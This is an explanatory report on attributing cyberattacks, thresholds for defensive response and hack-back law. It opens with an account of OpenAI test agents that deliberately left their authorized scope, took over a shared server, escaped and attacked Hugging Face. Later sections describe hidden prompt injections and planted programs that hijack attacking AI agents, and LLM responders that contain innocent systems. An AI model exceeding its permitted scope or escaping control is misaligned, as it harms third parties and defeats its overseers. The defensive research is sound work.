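Reuters and Modal's chief technology officer both called the agents rogue, and OpenAI describes their actions as unintended. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, who sued OpenAI on November 16, objects to this description. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* quotes him dismissing "science fiction fantasies of rogue AI systems run amok". He calls the attack the predictable result of a culture that put growth ahead of safety. OpenAI replied that the suit seems to single it out for a problem that every major AI developer has identified.

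The evidence supports part of each account. Nobody appears to have told the agents to attack Hugging Face. METR found that their instructions limited them to one specified weakness in a practice target, and that the agents recognized in their written reasoning that the attack was out of scope. But people at OpenAI chose to run the tests without the usual filters, gave the agents a shared server they could misuse, and restarted the tests after the agents had taken over that server. "Rogue" fairly describes how the agents departed from their task, but it is a poor answer to who was responsible, because only OpenAI could have prevented the tests from reaching the internet or stopped them once they had.

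OpenAI can reasonably argue that it couldn't have foreseen the escapes, since the agents exploited flaws that even the server's developer didn't know about. This argument is weaker for the July escape than for the first, because by then OpenAI had already seen the agents find such a flaw.

Schneier, a security expert, thinks the same attack would have caused an international crisis if it had come from a Chinese company's model. Hugging Face's logs could have looked the same in that case. Between July 13 and July 20, little public evidence would have contradicted a government that wanted to blame a foreign rival.

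According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, California's complaint says that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, although it had made only 27 cases public. These were not 80 successful attacks, and no court has tested the allegations. The number comes from OpenAI's own review, so it would leave out any activity that neither the company nor an outside researcher has yet traced to its agents.

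## How certain a defender must be before acting

How certain a defender must be depends on the action it plans to take. Hugging Face could safely cut off its intruder without knowing who it was, but retaliating on the same evidence would have been unsafe for anyone. A defender also needs to estimate realistically how likely it is to be right, because that likelihood is often far lower than its detector's accuracy suggests.

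### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a website receives traffic from 1 million sources, and 1 in 10,000 is hostile. Its detector flags 99 percent of hostile sources and 0.1 percent of innocent ones.

- Of the 100 hostile sources, it flags 99.
- Of the 999,900 innocent sources, it flags about 1,000.

Only 99 of roughly 1,100 flagged sources are hostile, or about 9 percent. Bayes' theorem gives the same answer:

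**P(hostile | flagged) = (0.0001 × 0.99) / (0.0001 × 0.99 + 0.9999 × 0.001) ≈ 0.09**

Most people guess a much higher figure because they forget how rare hostile sources are, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy. Catching every hostile source instead of 99 percent of them would barely change the figure, but cutting false alarms to 0.01 percent would raise it to about 50 percent.

Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied this reasoning to a small computer network with a few dozen users. He assumed that it produced 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would have to limit false alarms to about 1 in 100,000 innocent events for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. With false alarms on 1 in 1,000 innocent events, about 2 percent of its alarms would be real. He also cited studies of operators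 in places such as power stations and paper mills, which suggest that most people stop trusting an alarm well before half of its warnings are false.

His traffic figures were guesses, and a login page under constant attack would have a higher base rate and therefore more reliable alarms. Even a 9 percent probability is useful, since it is about 900 times the base rate. If another detector of the same quality flagged the same source, and the two made unrelated errors, the probability would rise to about 99 percent. But two detectors that react to heavy traffic will both flag an address that hundreds of households share, so the second alarm will add almost no evidence.

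### How doubt compounds

An investigator who wants to hold a machine's owner responsible has to be right about several things at once. Suppose the investigator believes that:

- the conduct was hostile, with a probability of 0.95;
- if it was hostile, the investigator has found the right machine, with a probability of 0.9;
- if it is the right machine, its owner was in control of it, with a probability of 0.8.

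The probability that all three judgments are correct is 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.8, or about 0.68. The investigator would therefore blame an innocent owner nearly a third of the time, even though each judgment seems fairly safe on its own. The most likely mistake is that somebody had hijacked the machine (17 percent), followed by picking the wrong machine (9.5 percent) and misreading innocent conduct (5 percent). More work on the log that recorded the conduct would address only the last and smallest of these risks.

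The 0.95 must already account for the base rate. If the alarm in the previous example is the only evidence of hostility, the chain starts at 0.09 and ends at about 0.06.

To disable the machine, a defender needs only the first two judgments in the chain, and the probability that both are correct is about 0.86.

### The action threshold

The comparison that Baliga and colleagues use for retaliation, p × B > (1 − p) × C, works for any response. As before, p is the probability that the target is right, B the benefit if it is and C the harm if it isn't. Solving for p gives the threshold:

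**p > C / (B + C)**

If a mistake does as much harm as a correct response does good, the defender needs to be more than 50 percent certain. If it does nine times as much harm, the defender needs to be more than 90 percent certain.

Some harm occurs even when the target is right, because other people share the target's address or machine. If D is the harm to these bystanders, the threshold becomes:

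**p > (C + D) / (B + C)**

If D is at least as large as B, the threshold is 100 percent or more, and no evidence about the attacker can justify the response.

The table applies the formula to three responses an online shop might consider. The amounts are invented, in arbitrary units.

| Response | B | C | D | Threshold ignoring bystanders | Threshold including them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block an address for ten minutes | 100 | 1 | 2 | 1% | 3% |
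| Have a cloud company suspend an account | 200 | 100 | 20 | 33% | 40% |
| Break into a machine and wipe it | 300 | 2,000 | 200 | 87% | 96% |

The 9 percent alarm is enough to justify the ten-minute block, even though the shop will usually be blocking an innocent visitor, and it would be enough even if the block did that visitor five times as much harm. Suspending the account requires confidence that it carried the attack, and 0.86 is more than enough. If a thief was using the account, suspension still stops the attack, and the owner's loss of access counts toward D. Wiping the machine is justified only if its owner is responsible, and 0.68 is far too low.

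The length of a block matters as much as the evidence for it. Suppose the attacker moves to another address within ten minutes, but the shop leaves the block in place for a day. B stays at 100, but if the harm is proportional to time, C grows to 144 and D to 288. A block that needed only 3 percent certainty then can't be justified at any level of certainty.

The formula compares a response with doing nothing, which makes drastic responses look better than they are. If the shop could get 100 of the 300 units of benefit from a simple block, wiping the machine would add only 200. With the other amounts unchanged, the threshold for wiping it would rise to 100 percent.

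A defender that leaves out C and D and counts only its own losses will set its threshold near zero. Leaving them out is tempting because other people suffer most of that harm.

### Whether to wait for better evidence

Suppose the shop is 50 percent sure that it has found the right cloud account. With the amounts in the table, suspending the account has an expected value of 0.5 × 200 − 0.5 × 100 − 20, or 30 units. The shop can instead wait an hour for the cloud company to check its records, which will show whether the account is the right one.

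If the attacker does half of the damage in that hour, a correct suspension will save only 100 units, but the shop will never suspend an innocent customer. Waiting is worth 0.5 × (100 − 20), or 40 units, so the shop should wait. If the attacker does three-quarters of the damage in that hour, waiting is worth 15 units, and the shop should act now.

Waiting helps only if it is likely to produce new evidence. In an 18-month simulation, *ARCANE* (2026) tested whether returning attackers could be recognized from the signals their software sent. Its average confidence stayed between about 0.15 and 0.20, far below the 0.85 it required, because skilled attackers looked too much alike. Collecting the same signals for more months didn't help. In the Treasury case, investigators could use the extra weeks to follow payments, which were a different kind of evidence.

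A defender can also decide in advance how long to wait before acting. Acting on every alarm is expensive when most are false, and ignoring alarms makes the detector useless, so *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies instead.

AI agents make waiting riskier. In *Synthetic APTs*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) had AI agents attack two practice networks while other agents defended them. The attackers won all ten contests on the business network, each within two or three hours, but none on the military network. A company that develops such agents led the research, but the attackers' speed on the business network is a reasonable warning to an organization that doesn't read its alarms until the next morning.

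### The case for responding automatically

The strongest argument for automatic response is that a person may respond only after the damage is done. A false alarm might lock an employee out for ten minutes, while a missed attack could expose every customer's records. People also respond slowly when there are many alarms, and they tire of false ones. If a response has a low threshold and the defender can undo it, human review may do more harm than the mistakes it prevents.

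*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) measured this tradeoff in a simulated company with 200 employees. When a person reviewed every alarm, the company contained 32 attacks, with a median containment time of 28.7 minutes. When a language model could isolate a suspect immediately or dismiss the alarm, the median fell to 8.9 minutes and human reviews fell from 76 to 6 a day. But the company contained only 17 attacks, partly because the model dismissed real ones. About 2 of its 16 daily containment actions were against innocent activity, such as an engineer dealing with an outage.

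That error rate would probably be much worse in a real company, because the simulation contained dozens of attacks a day. With a tenth as many attacks and the same amount of innocent activity, the model might take 1.4 correct actions a day and still make 2 mistakes, so more than half of its actions would be wrong.

*OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) tested four language models on 40 simulated incidents each. A model could investigate, isolate a computer, block a domain or reset a user's account, while the attack continued for up to 15 steps. The last column below is calculated from the two before it.

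| Model | Average step of first containment | Incidents with any containment | Incidents with a wrong containment | Share of incidents with containment that included a wrong one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4.1 | 100% | 82.5% | 83% |
| Gemini 3 | 8.6 | 75% | 57.5% | 77% |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 9.0 | 92.5% | 65% | 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.6 | 62.5% | 45% | 72% |

Barnes found that the models correctly identified the real threat whenever they acted, but often acted against something innocent as well. He describes the problem as one of restraint, and credits Sonnet 4.5 with more of it because it investigated longer and made the fewest mistakes. The last column suggests that Sonnet 4.5 made fewer mistakes because it contained something in fewer incidents. When it did, it was wrong about as often as DeepSeek 3.2. All four models took roughly half or more of their actions without first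 checking trustworthy evidence about the target. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

Checking the evidence before acting doesn't have to take long. *SENTINEL-RL* (2026) describes an automatic response system that allows only reversible containment, and only after a separate component has checked the evidence. The check took 0.07 seconds out of about 6.3, most of which a language model spent writing up the incident. A check that fast can use only evidence the defender already has, so it may catch a misread log but can't show whether a thief has taken over an account.

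Defenders rarely have to act outside their own systems to contain an attack quickly, which is the best reply to the argument for speed. Neither Treasury's supplier nor Hugging Face needed to. A defender can isolate one of its computers in seconds and then spend days working out who was responsible. If it isolates the wrong one, it suffers most of the harm itself, so it has good reason to take that harm into account, and it can usually reverse the mistake.

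This reply is weaker for a flood of traffic, which can fill a defender's internet connection before the defender's own filter can drop anything. The defender may then need its internet provider to filter the traffic, but the provider can do this without touching the machines that sent it. The need for speed is a good argument for automatic blocks and key changes but a poor one for automatic retaliation, because waiting an hour to wipe an attacker's machine usually does the defender little harm if its own systems are already safe.

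### Whether stated confidence can be trusted

The threshold is useful only if the defender's probabilities are well calibrated, meaning that claims it rates 90 percent likely are true about 90 percent of the time.

*The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) tested the calibration of 1,894 national security officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners by asking them to estimate the chances that statements about international affairs were true. Statements they considered 90 percent likely were true only 57 percent of the time, and those they considered 10 percent likely were true 32 percent of the time. The officials were overconfident in both directions, but more so when they thought a statement was likely to be true.

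If an investigator made the same error about having found the right machine, the real probability would be 0.57 instead of 0.9. The probability of the whole chain would then fall from 0.68 to 0.43.

But the officials were answering quick survey questions, not investigating attacks. An earlier study of 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts found that the analysts were underconfident. Careful analysis may therefore correct overconfidence, or even reverse it. Two minutes of training also significantly reduced the officials' overconfidence, which suggests that habit explains part of it.

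Analysts have few opportunities to improve at attribution in this way, because they rarely learn for certain who was responsible. Their evidence may also be getting weaker. In the business-network attacks, Balassone and colleagues told their agents to imitate five known hacking groups, and 55 to 80 percent of the techniques the agents used matched the official profile of the group they were imitating. The imitations might not have fooled an analyst, but analysts should be less confident in attributions based on a group's habits now that an agent can copy those habits from a public catalogue.

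Language models don't provide a reliable second opinion. *Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence* (Mezzi, Massacci and Tuma, 2025) tested three 2024 models on 350 published attack reports. Given a group's name and description but no examples, the models got the group's country wrong in 22 to 30 percent of cases. GPT-4o's confidence about the country differed from its accuracy by an average of 19 percentage points. This gap rose to 38 points when the model was given examples, and was 35 points after further training on the task.

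Specialized models can be more accurate. In *CyLens* (2025), GPT-4o identified the right attacker 40 percent of the time, while two models the researchers had built for the task did so 80 and 84 percent of the time. But an accurate model can still be poorly calibrated. A model that is right 84 percent of the time but always reports 99 percent confidence would mislead a defender who needs to be 90 percent certain before acting.

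A model may also seem to confirm an attribution because it was given the same intelligence as the people who made it. *The Attribution Story of WhisperGate* (Adamov and Carlsson, 2025) examines a 2022 attack on Ukrainian government organizations that investigators had already attributed to one unit of Russian military intelligence, although some of the technical evidence also resembled the work of another unit. ChatGPT favored the established answer, especially when the researchers gave it additional intelligence or trained it further. The paper concludes that AI can solve the attribution problem with proper training, but one case with a known answer is weak evidence for that. If the additional intelligence came from the original investigation, the model's agreement provides little independent support for the attribution.

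Newer models still have trouble stating their confidence. Canale scored two Gemini models with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a stated probability and the truth, where lower is better. One model scored 0.18 and the other 0.25, which is the score a model would get by answering "50 percent" every time. Some smaller models that Canale had trained to review alarms reported 90 percent confidence in every answer, so a rule that accepted answers at 90 percent confidence would have accepted all of them.

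Canale also tried to make a small model more careful by changing its rewards. The original rewards made it worthwhile to dismiss an alarm if the chance of a real attack was below 40 percent. A larger penalty for dismissing an attack lowered that threshold to about 15 percent, but this didn't ensure that the model would follow it. In one training run, the share of unfamiliar attacks that the model wrongly dismissed fell from 57 to 43 percent, while in another it rose from 68 to 70 percent.

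Limiting what the model could decide worked better. In Canale's most complete system, fixed rules sent the highest-risk alarms straight to a person, however confident the model might have been that they were harmless. A defender can apply the same principle to responses. Overconfidence hardly matters for a ten-minute block with a threshold of 3 percent, because probabilities of 57 and 90 percent both exceed it. It matters a great deal for wiping a machine, which would be justified at a claimed 97 percent but not at a real 80 percent.

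## Responses that limit harm to the wrong party

A defender unsure of its target can still choose a response that does little damage if the target is wrong. Canceling a stolen key changes only the defender's own system, while hacking back changes a machine that may belong to another victim. The table orders six responses by how far their effects reach.

| Response | What the defender must establish | Who suffers from a mistake | Can the defender undo it? |
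|---|---|---|---|
| End a session or revoke a credential | Which session or credential someone is misusing | The credential's rightful user | Yes, usually in minutes |
| Slow or challenge a source | The visible source | Everyone who shares it, but only slightly | Yes, at once |
| Ask a host or model vendor to act | Which account carried the conduct | The account's owner | Usually, if the host keeps the customer's data |
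| Redirect control traffic | Which domains or servers the attacker uses for control | Everyone else who uses them | Yes, but not the interruption |
| Clean infected machines under a court order | Which machines carry which malware | The machines' owners | Partly, since settings are easier to restore than files |
| Hack-back | Who controls the machine and what else depends on it | The machine's owner and anyone who relies on it | Often not |

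### Cutting off or slowing one client

Revocation can be very narrow if the defender can tell its clients apart. In *Optional Traps*, Ghifiardi (2026) built a small records service that leaked a real key, then replaced that key with a fake one. Any client that used the fake key lost access for 15 minutes. An attacking agent running on a small language model lost access in 19 of 20 sessions. In a separate test, the attacker held a valid key, but the service began refusing it within about 0.3 seconds of the attacker logging in to a decoy. Another client completed all 100 of its requests.

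The fake key identified the attacker but didn't make the records any safer. The agent stole the records in all 20 sessions when the real key was exposed and in none once Ghifiardi had removed it, whether or not the fake key was present. The precision depended on the test network, where the service could tell every client apart. Ghifiardi points out that outside the lab, a service that identifies clients by IP address could also cut off other people who share that address.

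When a defender knows only the address an attack comes from, a challenge harms innocent users less than a block. In the earlier example of a shared address, one person makes 6,000 password guesses an hour at a shop and ten others want to buy something. If the shop asks everyone at that address to solve a ten-second puzzle before each login attempt, and each shopper logs in once, the ten shoppers lose 100 seconds in total. The attacker would have to spend almost 17 hours solving puzzles to make the same 6,000 guesses. This works less well against an AI agent that can solve the puzzles itself, but it still delays each shopper by only ten seconds.

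### Asking a host or vendor first

A hosting company or model vendor can suspend a single account, whereas an outsider could only block an address that many customers share. The provider can also check its records before acting, so a defender can reasonably report an account on weaker evidence than the defender would need to shut it down directly.

The main risk of reporting to the host is that it ignores the report or warns the customer. LALIGA accuses Cloudflare of ignoring its notices, and US prosecutors allege that Medialand knowingly supplied criminals. A defender who suspects a host of helping the attacker has good reason to go to court instead, perhaps without telling the host. But a defender who keeps the case secret can't ask the host who else uses the service, and the host usually knows this best.

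### Microsoft's seizure of No-IP's domains

No-IP is a dynamic domain name service. It gives a customer's device a fixed hostname and keeps that name pointed at the device's current address, which may change often. The service helps people reach a home camera from work, but it also helps criminals who keep moving the server that controls their malware.

On June 30, 2014, a US court order gave Microsoft control of 23 of No-IP's domains. Microsoft said that criminals had used No-IP to infect and steal data from more than 7.4 million Windows users, according to *No-IP Domain System Users Return Online After Microsoft Takedown* (Lemos, 2014). Microsoft planned to filter traffic to the more than 18,400 hostnames it had listed as malicious and let all other traffic through.

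The harmless traffic didn't get through. A No-IP manager told Krebs on Security (2014) that Microsoft couldn't handle the volume. No-IP's *Details on Microsoft Takeover* (2014) says nearly 5 million hostnames stopped working. They belonged to 1.8 million customers, and Lemos reports that the last of them got service back after nearly a week.

About 270 other hostnames went down for every one on Microsoft's list. No-IP found only a little over 2,000 of the listed hostnames still active, and counting only those would make the ratio nearly 2,500 to 1. These figures come largely from No-IP, which had reason to emphasize the damage. But Microsoft settled the dispute and, according to No-IP, apologized to No-IP's customers.

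Microsoft had identified specific hostnames but seized whole domains, so innocent customers depended on a filter that failed. The harm would have been much the same even if its list of hostnames had been entirely correct. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, compares the seizure to taking over a shopping mall because of one mafia front, then locking the doors on all the shoppers. The EFF thinks the plan could have worked if Microsoft had had enough capacity.

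The court order didn't prevent the mistake. According to EFF, Microsoft applied for the order in secret and told the court that it would let other traffic through. No-IP had no chance to object or to tell the court how much traffic there was. No-IP also complains that Microsoft never reported the abuse to it. If No-IP had agreed to disable the 18,400 hostnames itself, the other customers would have stayed online.

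Redirecting or seizing control traffic is much safer when only the attacker uses the domains and servers. In March 2026, US authorities seized domains and virtual servers behind four botnets, including Kimwolf, that had together infected more than three million devices (Krebs on Security, 2026). This let them interrupt control of the botnets without entering anyone's home router. The same approach would have worked less well against the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because those agents sent commands through public datasets on Hugging Face's own website.

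### Removing malware from other people's routers

Taking over a control server leaves the malware on the infected machines. Removing it requires altering machines that usually belong to victims. The FBI has done this with a court's permission in several US operations.

The simplest example is the KV Botnet, which the Volt Typhoon hackers used. In early 2024 the Justice Department announced that it had deleted the botnet's malware from infected routers and blocked the routers from communicating with the devices that controlled the botnet. The FBI sent the instructions for this to hundreds of routers, according to SecurityWeek. The FBI had to recognize the malware on each router, but it didn't have to know which person at Volt Typhoon had used that router, or for what.

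Ordinary criminals had installed the Moobot malware on routers that still had their default passwords, and hackers from Russian military intelligence then used it to install their own files. In its operation against Moobot, the FBI could delete the files from a router without working out which group was responsible for them, as an investigator would have had to do before punishing anyone.

Operation Masquerade, the April 2026 operation against routers that Russian military intelligence had compromised, dealt with a different problem. The hackers had changed the routers' settings so that requests for website addresses went to servers they controlled. The FBI's commands collected evidence, restored the settings and closed the hackers' original way in. The Justice Department describes several safeguards:

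- A court authorized the operation.
- The government tested the commands on the affected router models and their software, with help from MIT Lincoln Laboratory.
- The commands did not collect the content of users' communications.
- Owners could reverse the changes by resetting the router or through its settings page.
- The FBI worked with internet providers to notify the owners.

The Moobot operation had similar limits. The FBI copied files before deleting them and made a reversible change to the routers' firewalls. It also briefly collected routing information, but not content, to see whether the hackers were trying to get back in, according to the Justice Department.

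These safeguards deal with most of what went wrong in the No-IP case. Testing reduces the risk of breaking a working router, and an owner can undo a change without waiting for the FBI to admit a mistake. But the owners didn't agree to the changes in advance, and some may have missed the notice. The evidence that the routers kept working comes from the government that changed them.

The scale of Operation Masquerade is unclear too. iTnews' *FBI remotely patched privately-owned routers to evict Russian GRU spies* says the FBI changed thousands of routers. But according to MeriTalk, officials gave no number and said only that the routers were in more than 23 states.

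A private company would struggle to reproduce these precautions during an attack. It might also face resistance. The hackers behind the Flax Typhoon botnet tried to stop the FBI from disrupting it, according to the Justice Department's *Court-Authorized Operation Disrupts Worldwide Botnet*. They failed, but a hurried amateur operation could leave the company and the hackers fighting for control of a household's router.

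### Mantis and the first content aimed at hostile agents

An AI agent reads what a server sends back, so a defender can plant content that changes what the agent does next. Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024), in *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker*, built an early system of this kind, called Mantis:

1. Mantis ran a decoy beside the real services, such as a file server that let anyone log in.
2. When an agent broke into the decoy, Mantis added instructions to the server's reply, hidden so that a person looking at the same reply normally wouldn't see them.
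3. The instructions either led the agent into an endless maze of fake folders or persuaded it to give the defender control of the machine it was running on.

The researchers tested Mantis against three attacking agents, which ran mainly on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on three very easy practice machines, with ten runs for each combination. Without Mantis, the agents broke in on at least six of every ten runs, and usually on nine or ten. With it, fewer than 3 percent of attacks succeeded, and Mantis trapped the agent or took over its machine about 95 percent of the time. Because the targets were so easy, an agent could often find the real weakness within a few steps, which made this a hard test for the defense.

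The result is now mainly of historical interest. *Red-Teaming the Agentic Red-Team* (Pasquini, Bazyli and colleagues, 2026), co-written by one of Mantis's creators, reports that hidden instructions of this kind are mostly ineffective against current models, which reliably recognize them.

### Decoys that keep an agent busy

Researchers have since relied more on ordinary-looking decoys. *Cloak, Honey, Trap* (Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky, 2025) combines false leads, fake credentials and loops that exploit weaknesses in language models, such as limited memory. OpenAI has also recommended decoys, and Tracebit, a company that works on deception, quotes it as saying after the Hugging Face attack that "uncertainty ultimately slows down an attacker."

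Fixed decoys have only a modest effect on recent models. *AgentSnare* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested six common decoy tactics on six models and found that the decoys influenced, on average, less than 20 percent of the agents' steps. The agents noticed inconsistencies and went back to the real target.

AgentSnare therefore creates new fake files and records as the agent explores. In tests with four models and 15 web applications that had real, known flaws, each of the 60 pairings got up to three attempts. No agent exploited a real target. The decoy received 49.9 percent of the agents' actions, and 89.5 percent of their claims of success relied on evidence from it. An agent that concludes it has succeeded may well stop attacking, which is better for the defender than a delay.

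*A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (Roh, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that confirms a client is hostile and then sends all of that client's later requests to an isolated copy of the website. In about half of the runs with one attacking agent, the agent's exploit worked on the copy while the real site remained intact. Anything the agent sends before the system confirms that the agent is hostile can still harm the real site.

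Attackers can prepare their agents for decoys. Pasquini and colleagues, in their work on identifying models, cite an agent that recognized open-source decoys 97 percent of the time when its prompt described what to look for, and 19 percent of the time when it did not.

### Decoys that strike back

AgentTrap is one of two other systems from 2026 that try to take something from the attacker. Its decoy persuades the agent to hand over its API key, the credential that bills its model use to an account with the vendor. *AgentTrap* (Wang, Yu and Sun, 2026) reports tests of eight agents, each run three times with each of two models, for 48 runs. Successful attacks on the real target fell from 46 to 38, or from 95.8 to 79.2 percent of runs.

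The decoy captured a key in nine runs (18.8 percent). All nine involved two agents running on DeepSeek models. Several agents running on Claude models recognized the trick and refused to give up the key. Another agent, Strix, couldn't have given up its key because its tools ran in a separate environment without access to it.

Pasquini, Bazyli and colleagues built BlackSea, in which the defender leaves a program that looks necessary for the attack, and the agent downloads and runs it. The defender doesn't need to persuade the agent to follow any instructions. The researchers tried three such programs on ten agents, rebuilt in a common test framework, with six leading models. The agents executed the planted program in 176 of 180 runs, or 97.8 percent, although they inspected it first. In the other four, the model declined the assignment at the start.

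Running the program gives the defender control of the place where the agent executes commands, which may be an isolated part of the operator's machine. Of the 12 agents the researchers examined, 10 had flaws that would let a defender reach the machine itself. This is strong evidence that counterattacks on agents can work. But the tests used attacking agents in controlled environments, so they provide no evidence about who owns the machine running the agent in a real attack.

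### Whether planted content selects its own target

Pasquini and colleagues argue that it is reasonable to assume malice in anyone who exploits a decoy. If they are right, planted content affects only hostile agents, because no other agent would go far enough to trigger it. The content also returns over the connection that the agent opened, so unlike an address block, it can't affect an uninvolved neighbor who shares the agent's address.

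A harmless agent can also trigger a decoy. In one of Ghifiardi's tests, five attacking agents and one legitimate agent shared the records service. The legitimate agent had the correct key in its instructions, but it found the planted key, used that instead and lost access. It was one of the five agents that the service cut off. This was a single test with a small model, and a better model might make fewer mistakes.

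Even an agent that is attacking may belong to an innocent person. When a prompt injection turns the price-comparing agent against a shop, the shop's decoy correctly identifies the agent's conduct as hostile. But if the decoy then takes over the agent's machine, the shop has broken into the computer of someone who only wanted to compare prices.

The machine an attacker uses may also belong to another victim. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from a sandbox that a Modal customer had rented. If Hugging Face had planted a program like BlackSea's, the agents might have run it in that customer's sandbox, or on the Hugging Face servers they had already hijacked. The program would not have taken over an OpenAI machine in either case.

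Counterattacks may hit hijacked agents more often than they hit well-prepared attackers. An agent that obeys hidden text on a web page is probably also likely to fall for a decoy, while a careful attacker can isolate its agent's tools and credentials, as Strix does. These studies don't measure this, but the possibility is a good reason to doubt that counterattacks with high success rates in tests would reliably hit the responsible party in practice.

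In the discussion of certainty, the investigator's chain of probabilities came to about 68 percent. If a planted decoy made it certain that the conduct was hostile and that the machine was the right one, the total would rise only to 80 percent, because the owner might still not be in control of the machine. That is well below the 96 percent threshold for wiping a machine in the same discussion.

How much this matters depends on what the content does. The harm from a wrong target is roughly as follows:

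- **A maze of fake folders** wastes the agent's time. Mantis's maze was also designed to run up the cost of the model, and an innocent owner would have to pay that bill.
- **An isolated copy of a website** protects the real one, but a customer sent there by mistake might place an order that never arrives. A visible block would at least tell the customer that something was wrong.
- **A captured API key** could expose an innocent owner's account. The defender could limit the harm by reporting the key to the vendor, which can cancel it and contact the owner, instead of using it.
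- **A program that takes over the machine** exposes everything else on it.

A maze that ends after a few minutes is comparable to slowing a source, and a defender can justify it on similar evidence. A program that takes control belongs in the last row of the table. Pasquini and colleagues accept that Mantis's more aggressive mode and BlackSea can count as hack-back, which they say makes them unsuitable for general use.

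### The case for hack-back

Supporters of hack-back argue that the victim can act when nobody else will. Tracing an attacker through relays normally requires several companies to cooperate. Johnson describes how a defender can trace the attacker without them by entering the nearest machine through the same flaw the attacker used, watching where its instructions come from, and repeating the process until they reach the attacker's computer. Personal data on that computer might then identify the attacker.

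They also expect it to stop attacks and make them more expensive. Pasquini and colleagues say that a defender who controls the attacker's machine could collect intelligence, disrupt the campaign or use the machine to get further into the attacker's network. An attacker who expects this has to spend more on protecting its systems. A bill introduced in Congress in 2017 and again in 2019 would have protected some victims from prosecution if they entered an attacker's computer to identify the attacker, interrupt the attack or monitor the attacker's behavior.

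The owners of the machines in between have a strong objection. If an attacker uses five relays, the defender has to break into five machines that probably belong to innocent people before reaching the attacker's own. If each break-in has a 2 percent chance of disabling the machine, the chance of disabling at least one is almost 10 percent. One of them could be a clinic's router, and the clinic would have no way of knowing that the second intruder meant well.

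Supporters have three main replies. First, they say the law could restrict hack-back to careful, supervised operations. The bill would have required a victim to notify the FBI, wait for an acknowledgment, and explain how it would avoid damaging intermediaries' computers. This would discourage reckless attacks. But a victim often won't know what an intermediary's computer does until after breaking into it, and the FBI's acknowledgment doesn't confirm that the victim has the right target.

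Another reply is that intermediaries share the blame if they leave their machines insecure. Johnson cites Knake and Yannakogeorgos, who make a similar argument about countries. They argue that holding a country partly responsible for attacks through its compromised systems would give it a reason to improve security and cooperate with investigators. Such pressure may be useful, and some intermediaries are careless, perhaps including the owners of the KV Botnet's outdated routers. Carelessness may justify disconnecting a router that is attacking people, but it is a poor reason to let a stranger search or damage it.

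The best argument for letting companies hack back into a hijacked machine is that its owner is already a victim and may be better off if somebody removes the malware. The FBI's router operations support this, but they also weaken the case for letting private victims do the same, because they involved testing, a court's approval and an effort to notify the owners. Supporters can fairly answer that the FBI won't do this for every company under attack, but a company can still protect its own systems and report the accounts involved while it waits. Johnson describes hack-back as a way of tracing attackers but doesn't think retaliation is a sustainable strategy, and would rather spend the effort on making systems harder to attack.

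## What the law requires before a response reaches other people's systems

A defender can usually block traffic or cancel keys on its own systems without anyone's permission. Entering somebody else's machine requires legal authority, which private companies in the United States almost never have. Governments have more authority, but a government that acts against the wrong country may break international law, even if its evidence looked good.

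### Why US law forbids most hack-back

The main US hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, broadly prohibits knowingly accessing a computer without the owner's authorization and causing harm, even if the motive is good. The law firm Wiley explains in *House Bill Would Allow "Hacking Back" in Defense of Private Networks* that this effectively rules out traditional hack-back.

Suppose a shop traces password guesses to a hijacked home router, then logs in to the router and deletes the malware. The owner never agreed to this, so the shop may have committed the same offense as the hijacker. The shop would also lack permission if the router belonged to the attacker. Cooley's *New Federal Program Deputizes Private Companies to 'Hack Back'* (2026) points out that anyone who suffers damage or loss from a violation can also sue.

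The Act exempts lawfully authorized investigations by law enforcement agencies, so with a court's approval the FBI can do things to infected routers that a company can't. According to IR Global's *Is The Cyber Posse A Good Idea?* (2026), private companies have never had their own exemption.

### The Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act

In October 2017, Representatives Tom Graves and Kyrsten Sinema introduced the *Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act* (2017), a bill to create two exceptions, one for beacons and one for entering an attacker's computer.

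A beacon is code that reports its location after an intruder copies it from the defender's computer. Under the bill, a beacon couldn't destroy data, impair the essential functions of the attacker's computer or intentionally create a back door. A stolen document that sends back an IP address would probably have qualified, but BlackSea's planted program would not have, because it is in effect a back door.

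The exception for entering "the computer of the attacker" was available only to victims of a persistent intrusion who wanted to identify, interrupt or monitor the attacker. They couldn't intentionally destroy other people's data or recklessly cause financial loss.

The bill had separate rules for relays, which it called intermediary computers and defined as those "not under the ownership or primary control of the attacker" but used by the attacker to launch or hide the attack. It barred defenders from intentionally gaining remote access to them. Another clause implied that some reconnaissance on them was acceptable but didn't explain how much. That might have let a defender check from outside which services a relay runs, but hardly use Johnson's method of breaking into each relay in turn. The bill would therefore have been of little use against an attacker who hides behind relays.

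"Primary control" is also a poor test for a hijacked machine. A household uses its router every day, but an attacker who has taken it over can command it at any time. If a court found that the attacker had primary control, the household would lose the protection that the bill gave to intermediaries.

The bill was vague about attribution too. Its introductory findings called for qualified defenders with "a high degree of confidence in attribution", but the operative clauses set no level of confidence and didn't define a qualified defender. If a company broke into a clinic's router, honestly believing it belonged to the attacker, it would not have intentionally entered an intermediary's computer, which the bill forbade. But the bill allowed entry only to the attacker's computer, so a court would have had to decide whether the bill covered an honest mistake.

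The required notice to the FBI wouldn't have established whether the defender had the right target, because the defender would have had to name the target but not justify the choice. Defenders could have asked for a fuller review under a two-year pilot program, and the FBI could have chosen which requests to handle first.

Even a defender who followed every rule would have had a defense only against criminal charges under this Act. Americans whose computers the defender entered could still sue, and other countries' hacking laws would still apply.

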